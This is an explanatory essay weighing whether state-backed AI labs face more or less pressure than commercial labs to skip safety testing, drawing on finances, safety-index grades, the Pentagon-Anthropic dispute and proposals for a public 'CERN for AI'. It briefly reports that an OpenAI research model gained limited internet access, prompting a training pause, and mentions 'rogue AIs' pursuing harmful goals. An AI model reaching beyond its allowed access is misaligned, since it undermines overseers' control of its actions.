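# Whether state-backed AI labs face more or less pressure to cut safety corners than commercial labs

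## State-backed labs, commercial labs and what it means to cut a safety corner

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs are organisations that train AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding tools and automated research. The best-known ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies or parts of companies. A commercial lab depends on investors and customers for its money, even if some of its customers are governments. A state-backed lab is one that a government owns, mainly funds, or has commissioned to build a national model. Governments from Switzerland to South Korea now support such labs, often to get sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that the government controls and foreign suppliers cannot cut off.

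A careful developer checks what its model could help people do, protects the model from theft and publishes the results of its checks. These steps take time and money. A lab cuts a safety corner when it skips, shortens or overrides a safety step that it or its field would otherwise think necessary, in order to save some of that time or money. People disagree about whether state backing makes a lab more or less likely to do this. The question matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because mistakes with them could do the most harm.

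People who expect state-backed labs to be more careful usually point to the competition between companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a real risk that this competition drives the leading labs into a race to the bottom, and notes that OpenAI expresses much the same worry in its charter. *Should we nationalize AI development*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premise that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) takes everything, so companies put capability ahead of safety. It argues that a single public agency formed by merging the companies would have less reason to fear a rival and could spend relatively more of its time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. A milder version of the argument, which doesn't require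 a merger, is that a lab without revenue targets is freer to delay a release or publish bad news about its own model.

The opposite answer is that governments race too, for prizes they may value more than money. In January 2026 the US Department of War issued three memoranda, which the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the instruction to commanders that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, also listed test and evaluation among the barriers that his department would treat as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth was instructing a military that buys and uses AI,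 not a lab that trains it. Still, a company's chief executive is unlikely to state a preference for speed over safety so openly in writing.

### Who owns the lab, who pays and who sets the dates

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "state-backed", which combines three separate facts about a lab: who owns it, who funds it, and who sets its goals and deadlines (its "direction"). Scholars of public administration drew a similar distinction long before today's AI programmes, under the name "publicness". *Dimensions of publicness and organizational performance* (2011), a review of earlier studies, divides publicness into ownership, funding and control. It found that publicness affects efficiency and equity, but that the size of the effect, and even whether it was positive or negative, varied with how each study was designed.

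In an early test of the idea, Bozeman and Bretschneider compared two definitions of publicness across a sample of research laboratories, one based on legal ownership and the other on how far political authority influences the organisation. Each definition explained something that the other missed. *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, which draws on survey data from 966 laboratories, concludes that classifying labs as government, industry or university reveals little about their structure or behaviour. It proposes classifying them by their mix of political and market influence instead. That is a good reason not to expect all state-backed AI labs to face the same pressure to cut safety corners.

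AI developers fall into at least four classes once ownership, funding and direction come apart.

Public research labs are the simplest class. EPFL and ETH Zurich, two public universities, lead the Swiss AI Initiative with the national supercomputing centre, and academics run its language model, Apertus. The ETH Board is contributing 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The computing may be the larger contribution, since EPFL's *Apertus* records more than 10 million hours of processor time on the national supercomputer. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory belongs in the same class by ownership and funding but has larger ambitions.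 MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory describes it as one of the front-runners of advanced AI development in China and a leader in safety research.

In a second class, private companies build a national model under a state programme. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry picks the competing teams, decides when to evaluate them, and set them a target of about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Even a single team can include both public and private organisations. ETRI, a government-funded research institute, joined a consortium led by a company, NC AI, and the consortium got its data and processors from two state agencies.

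Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, shows that a state may back a lab while owning very little of it. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government covers up to 40 per cent of the processor costs of the companies it selects. In return, it was expected to receive one or two per cent of Sarvam's shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. The subsidy did not give the government full control over the company either. In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service that would run models from several developers, some of them Chinese, and critics asked whether a company with subsidised processors should build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, thought the question legitimate but put more of the blame on policy. The government replied that its aid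 went to building Indian models and that the company's commercial services were a separate matter, according to Amar Ujala's Hindi-language report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

The US government owns the Department of Energy's laboratory sites, but contractors run them day to day. Iowa State University, for example, operates Ames Laboratory, and Stanford University operates SLAC. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* traces this arrangement to the wartime Manhattan Project. The government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over safety, security and spending, while the contractor supplies the management and the scientists. The department's 17 national laboratories now also carry out the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and the department's *Genesis Mission* lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft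 among the collaborators.

The last type of lab, a company with a large state customer, is still a commercial lab. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). A dispute over how much control such a customer has later went to court. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon demanded the right to every lawful use and labelled the company a security risk. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats that distinction as central to the case. A customer that can only stop buying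 has less power over a lab than an owner does, though if the contract is large, it may still have enough to influence what the lab does.

*Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how the US government might come to control AI labs, reaches a similar view by considering the government's interests. It expects the government to want only certain kinds of control, chiefly over uses that affect national security, and to see no great need to own the labs to get them.

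### The steps a developer can cut

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) provides a convenient list of what safety work involves. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and secure unreleased models. The steps fall into five categories, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

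| Safety step | How a developer might cut it | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Run fewer tests, shorten them, or release despite a bad result | The published summary and the behaviour of the released model, but rarely the tests that the lab dropped |
| Outside review | Use no outside evaluator, or allow one too little time or access | Whether an evaluator took part, and its findings if it is free to publish |
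| Safeguards against misuse | Loosen the filters and the training that make a model refuse harmful requests | A good deal, since anyone with access can try such requests |
| Security | Protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less well | Almost nothing until a theft or leak comes to light |
| Publication of results | Issue the safety report late, thin or not at all | Whether and when it appeared, but not what the lab left out |

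Safeguards are the easiest item to check on a public chatbot, but they are harder to check on a version built for one government customer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", which became public only through a lawsuit over public records. The request does not prove that OpenAI delivered such a tool.

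Security is even harder for outsiders to check. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Those summaries are confidential too, so the public can learn least about a model during the months before its release.

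The law's heavier duties, including the published framework and the summaries of risk assessments, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lab funded by public grants could train an equally powerful model and have to disclose little more than its release date, languages and intended uses. The legal definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Some public labs disclose far more than any law requires (the Swiss team opens its training data and code to inspection), but a military project might publish nothing. Comparing the number of safety reports that labs publish would therefore partly measure differences in disclosure rules.

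### When skipping a step pays

A small piece of bookkeeping helps to keep the sources of pressure apart. Let V be the value to the lab of meeting its goal, and Δp the added chance of meeting it if the lab skips a given safety step. Let L be the loss that the lab itself would bear from an accident, and Δr the added chance of an accident if it skips the step. The lab gains from skipping when

V × Δp > L × Δr

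In an invented example, the goal is worth 100 to the lab, and skipping a round of tests raises the chance of reaching it by five percentage points, so the expected gain from skipping is V × Δp = 100 × 0.05 = 5. The lab would lose 200 in an accident, and skipping makes one more likely by one percentage point, so the expected loss is L × Δr = 200 × 0.01 = 2. The gain is larger than the loss, so the lab skips the tests. If L were 600 instead, the expected loss would be 600 × 0.01 = 6, and the lab would do better to run them.

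The same condition, rearranged, is V / L > Δr / Δp. With these odds the right-hand side is 0.2, so the lab runs the tests only if its loss from an accident would be more than five times the value of the goal. Doubling both V and L doesn't change the decision. Higher stakes alone therefore don't make a national project more reckless or more careful than a start-up. At the same odds, state backing increases the pressure to skip the tests only if it raises V relative to L.

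L also excludes other people's losses. Suppose the accident would cause the rest of the world a loss of 10,000. Skipping the tests then adds an expected loss of 100 for other people, while the lab gains 5. A lab with L = 200 that considers only its own gains and losses still skips the tests.

State backing could raise or lower V. Public money makes it easier for a lab to survive delays. The Swiss team, for example, has no investors to lose if its next model is a month late. But a government that has promised its voters a national model, or fears a rival state, may value success more than any investor would, and the terms of its support can make success more valuable to the lab too. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that only three of the five original Korean teams were still in the competition by September 2026. Part of a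 company's goal in such a contest is to avoid elimination.

Δp depends mostly on deadlines. Saving a week may determine whether a lab has a model ready to show at a summit, but it matters little to a lab with no fixed date. Governments often set such deadlines, though companies also have product launches and funding rounds. Δp also depends on how far behind a lab is, since a lab two years behind the leaders will not catch them by skipping two weeks of tests.

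The effect on L is the hardest to guess. Companies can face lawsuits over their products, and a state can cover such losses for a lab. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses cases against the chatbot company Character.ai. American nuclear law already provides this kind of cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Department of Energy must indemnify its contractors against public liability for nuclear incidents, currently up to about $16.6 billion, according to the US Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Coverage and DOE Transport of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). On the arithmetic above, such indemnity lowers L and makes skipping more attractive.

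The US Department of Energy (2023) disagreed in its report to Congress, maintaining that the indemnity supports nuclear safety practices, though it is not neutral about its own scheme. A better reply is that the same law lets the department penalise contractors for safety violations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes. Such a penalty can apply even when no accident follows, which adds a cost of skipping that the simple rule omits. The act covers nuclear incidents and not AI, but a government could write similar terms for an AI contractor. L also has a political side. A minister may lose office over an accident that a company would settle out of court, or may be able to classify the whole affair.

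That leaves Δr, which probably depends less on who backs a lab than on what its model can do and where people use it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that keeping very powerful AI safe and secure may be beyond the private sector, so state backing might lower Δr by bringing in skills that companies lack. It might also raise Δr by putting models into weapons systems, where errors can kill people. For a modest research model, skipping a test may add hardly any risk. A public lab well behind the frontier could therefore cut corners for years without an accident, and its clean record would be poor evidence of how it would act with a frontier model.

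## How revenue, investors and customers press commercial labs

A commercial lab commits to paying for computing long before it knows what the resulting model will earn. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised suppliers $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, covering that sum would take about 13 years of revenue, so the company must either keep growing very fast or get out of some of its contracts. At least one of them is fairly easy to leave. *Meet the father of Claude*, published by inter.capital, describes a deal for SpaceX's computing clusters that costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

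OpenAI and Anthropic both spend more than they earn. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

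Anthropic's net loss for the quarter looks much worse, at $23.3 billion, but net losses are a poor guide to how much financial pressure a lab is under. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, attributes an $80 billion loss in the first half of the year to accounting, since a rise in the value of the company's shares forced it to revalue notes it had issued. Cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

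Investors add to the pressure because they buy shares at prices that assume growth, and they may see safety steps as a risk to earnings. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most of any initial share sale on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had advised buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

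Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some protection from shareholders who think this way. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote out a chief executive for delaying a model, though they can sell their shares. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust is built for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and the founders and employees can together overrule it.

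Customers can leave faster than investors. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A business that pays by usage can send next month's work to another developer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 1,127 per cent in the year to the third quarter, an average of about 87 per cent a quarter, but by only about 45 per cent in the third quarter itself. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to model quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, a few months without the best model slowed the company's growth considerably.

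A lab's release schedule therefore depends on when its rivals release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that short, dropping a month of tests may decide which company has the best model on sale, so Δp is large in the inequality for skipping a step. More competitors may make the problem worse, as they do in one well-known race model.

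The companies could agree to slow down together, much as Covid-19 vaccine makers jointly pledged not to rush. But a regulator might treat a joint pause as competitors conspiring to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from agreeing to one, even if their fears are legally unfounded.

### Where safety work has given way

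In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that the company was giving testers days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said that automation had made its testing faster. Automation may well have sped up some tests, but it doesn't help much with dangers that testers find only after weeks of experimenting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before it published the model card, the document that summarises a model's tests.

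Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more systematic evidence for 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

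| Developer | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
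| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

All nine are companies, so the index can't show whether a public lab would do better, but it does show how much commercial labs differ. All of them need customers, yet Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's. The companies with the strongest models tend to have the best grades, which fits the idea that a lab struggling to catch up cuts back on safety. But a smaller company may also get a lower grade because it has fewer people to write safety documents, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the nine companies have published no safety framework.

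Some of the reviewers' findings concern timing. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers also found that no company had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the models they graded. Several companies have run such trials on other models, but the trials are slow because they need human participants, so a company in a hurry might skip them.

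The labs have also weakened their promises to hold back dangerous models. In early 2026 Anthropic revised its policy on when it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. It still promises to delay, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the text quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework update that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own.

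Clauses like these are defensible because a careful lab that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one without making anyone safer. But several labs now make their caution depend on one another's conduct, so the least careful developer near the frontier can lower the standard for all of them. The old promises were costly to keep, and the companies gave them up at about the time their models became capable enough for the promises to matter.

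### What holds commercial labs back

A lab with a bad reputation can lose staff as well as sales. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes putting pressure on rivals by asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic has also felt such pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

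Lawsuits give companies another reason to be careful, mostly about harms with identifiable victims. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they attribute to chatbots. In one case, Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Meta faces a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, as the Future of Life Institute notes. Such sums raise L, the loss that a lab would itself bear from an accident. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so for a very large catastrophe L is far smaller than the damage. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such a warning informs buyers of the shares, but it also makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

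Business customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so a lab can profit from some safety work. These customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to build a weapon, and they probably would not notice if a lab dropped those tests.

The best evidence that commercial pressure has limits is that two leading labs slowed down in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic acted without any such incident, by Amodei's account. He announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights better. Anthropic also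 paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

This went further than the company had led investors to expect. After reading its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The move may also have gone further than the revised policy required, since that policy ties delays to a significant lead and Amodei says rivals are only months apart.

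The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who gives the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The group sees more promise in Anthropic's trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. It predicts that if Anthropic kept to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would be put off by about two weeks. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to impose would put it off by about two months.

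Anthropic said it wanted to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on those could help a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But the low estimate suggests that the company gave up less than "six weeks" implies, because if research continued almost as before, so did much of the work on the next product.

The direct cost is hard to estimate. Six weeks of the SpaceX contract cost about $1.7 billion, but a lab can use those processors to serve customers or run smaller experiments while a big training run is on hold. Anthropic held about $131 billion before its share sale, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could easily afford that amount. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and rumours of a code-breaking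 breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the same weekend.

A weaker competitor would find a similar delay much harder. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI's adjusted loss is about $5 billion every six weeks, and a company losing that much without OpenAI's access to money might not survive long enough to benefit from its caution. The pressure is probably greatest on a lab that is just behind the leaders and short of cash, since it could lose its only chance to have the best model on the market by waiting six weeks. Both of the autumn's pauses came from companies at the top of the safety index, so they are weak evidence of how a lab under that much pressure would act.

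The same two companies have let in outside evaluators. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access an employee has. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and set out the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Evaluators inside a company can see shortcuts that never appear in a safety report. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them when they become inconvenient. Amodei wants a law that would oblige every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators.

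### When the customer is a state

A government can use a lab's need for business to make it drop a safety limit. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) tried this with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the department was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about that much every day, so losing the contract alone would not have been much of a threat.

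Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute as the federal appeals court in Washington described it in its opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on autonomous killing and domestic mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

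The designation ended a contract and also restricted defence contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic stood to lose business from companies that did not object to its terms. In the inequality for skipping a step, that loss amounts to a penalty for keeping a safeguard, and it applies whether or not an accident happens.

The department has a reasonable case that Congress and the courts, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may do. But a model can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the developer usually knows more about its reliability than the customer. Hegseth's three-day deadline left little time to discuss this.

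The courts have so far split. Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against one designation. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,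 Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Competition strengthened the Pentagon's position, because a state with several suppliers doesn't need to persuade any particular one. Axios reports that within hours of the department's move against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics argued that its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans. Anthropic did benefit somewhat from the public's response, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after its refusal.

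Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Once the military has a model, the developer may not know whether the remaining limits are being followed. The institute recounts that a journalist asked Amodei about an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

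Hegseth's determination punished Anthropic for restricting its model, but the US government has also pressed the company to restrict a model more. In June 2026, three months after the determination, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the public. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the release on national security grounds.

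## The case that public funding lets a lab be careful and open

In both disputes, the US government pressed a company from outside, with contracts and orders. Some researchers would rather have governments pay for labs that don't need to sell anything. The most detailed plan is for a European "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states founded together in 1954. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, most of it for data centres.

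Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, proposes a different design in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Governments would provide most of the funding for a network of non-profit labs in several democracies, but would not run them. The labs would build defences against "rogue AIs", powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals.

Bengio has since put part of this into practice. His non-profit, LawZero, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, as Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Only two governments are involved, which is well short of a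 network, and the sum is less than a hundredth of what the CERN for AI would need.

A third group of writers uses "public AI" to mean models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) compares the idea to a national health service or a public library.

### What public money is supposed to change

Bengio argues that the need for revenue can affect what kind of AI a company builds, as well as whether it skips tests. Investors expect sales to rise, so a company has to pursue as many sources of income as it can. He thinks an AI that can't act on its own would be safer but have far fewer commercial uses. A company might therefore never seriously consider that design, while a lab with no revenue target could choose it from the start.

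OpenAI might have been publicly funded. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that it had sought public funding before turning to investors, but had found no interest. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that in a better-run country "this would be a public sector project".

But public ownership doesn't by itself remove revenue targets. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki write that the institution they propose would deliver "societal, not shareholder, value" and so avoid many of the dangerous competitive dynamics among companies. They also describe a potential multi-trillion-euro market share for Europe and propose a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial models. Member states that had been promised dividends would presumably press for them.

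The claim about delay is stronger. Under the European plan, each research programme gets five to seven years, and the institution would count as a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. On those terms Δp, the added chance of success from skipping a step, is small, so a researcher has little reason to drop a month of tests. The original CERN kept its Large Hadron Collider shut for more than a year of repairs after an accident in 2008.

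Long grants don't remove the fear of a rival, though. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also wants a CERN for AI, but he expects it to have time for safety because it would combine the efforts of many companies and countries and get far ahead of everyone else. The European institution would begin far behind. Reddel and Pataki call it perhaps the EU's "last chance to catch up" and want it to compete with the leading companies by 2026, but that year has arrived and no such institution exists. If its founders believed this was their last chance, they would find it hard to accept a delay for extra tests.

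Vincent and colleagues point out that outside researchers often can't study the inner workings of a company's model, and that companies have revealed less as competition has grown. A public lab has no trade secrets to protect, so it can be as open as the Swiss team behind Apertus. Petropoulos and colleagues would make openness the default and treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme.

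All of these writers accept some secrecy. Bengio wants defensive research to stay confidential, because a published defence is easier to get around. The European plan has a secure tier for sensitive work. The institution would at first publish its models, then license riskier ones to vetted firms, and finally keep the most dangerous ones on its own computers. Vincent and colleagues concede that for some models transparency may be "in direct tension with safety".

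Keeping a model's weights secret weakens the case less than it may seem to, because a lab can still publish the fact that the model failed a test. Openness about test failures is what matters for whether labs cut safety corners. A lab with no sales to lose has less reason to hide failures, though it may still want to avoid embarrassing a minister.

The last claim is that a public lab owes a duty to everyone its work affects. In the earlier invented example, skipping the tests gained the lab 5 and gave it an expected loss of 2, while other people bore an expected loss of 100. If the lab gave other people's losses even 4 per cent of the weight it gave its own, it would count a loss of 2 + 0.04 × 100 = 6. That is more than the gain of 5, so even a fairly weak public duty would lead the lab to run the tests.

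It matters who counts as the public, because a national lab answers to one country's taxpayers, while much of the damage from a dangerous model could fall abroad. The European plan would require its board to serve the citizens of all participating countries, which is broader but still leaves out most of the world. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) wants societies to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good, partly because he regards the risks as global.

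### Keeping politicians at a distance

Bengio doesn't trust governments much more than investors. He warns that governments may attach conditions to their funding, because a state could want the lab's advances for military or economic dominance, or for use against its opponents at home. Pressure from "either commercial or national interests" could start an arms race in which safety gets too little priority. The labs he proposes would therefore have rules against using AI for dominance, and several democracies would negotiate the funding together so that no single one could rewrite the mission. His argument gives only limited support to state-backed labs in general, because a national champion, or a lab under a defence ministry, would fail his conditions.

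Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks the original CERN's structure shields it from political pressure in a way that "even national labs" can't match. A treaty makes CERN an intergovernmental organisation with legal privileges and immunities, and its member states fund it directly. Each member state has one vote on the council, and most decisions need only a simple majority, so no single government can take control.

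A treaty protects a lab from one government acting alone. It would offer less protection if most members wanted the same thing, and in AI they might, since governments would probably join because they all felt behind. Particle physics has also had little military or commercial value for a long time, so ministers have had few reasons to interfere with it. They would take much more interest in a treaty organisation with a model that could find flaws in every bank's software.

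Petropoulos and colleagues advise against copying CERN's treaty, because negotiating one takes years. They prefer a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can start work within months, even though it would have less of the insulation from politics that they value. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, was running ten months after the proposal to create it.

The proposed institution would have a board of political representatives, on the theory that open political control is better than hidden influence. The board would decide large strategic questions and leave daily work to the directors. An expert panel outside the directors' authority would audit compliance with the safety framework, which is a real safeguard against a director who rushes. But the politicians would appoint the experts, approve the framework and make the final decision on major releases, and the panel would help write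 the framework it audits. The panel would be a weak independent check if the pressure to release a model early came from the politicians themselves.

### Why a public manager may cut less

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) provides the economic theory behind this argument. It examines when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private supplier, using prisons as an example. A prison contract can't list every situation in which a guard may use force, and a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less trained guards without breaking its terms. Quality that a contract can't specify well enough to enforce is called non-contractible. Much of the care that goes into AI safety is non-contractible. For example, a contract can require a set of tests, but it can't easily require the testers to follow up a strange result.

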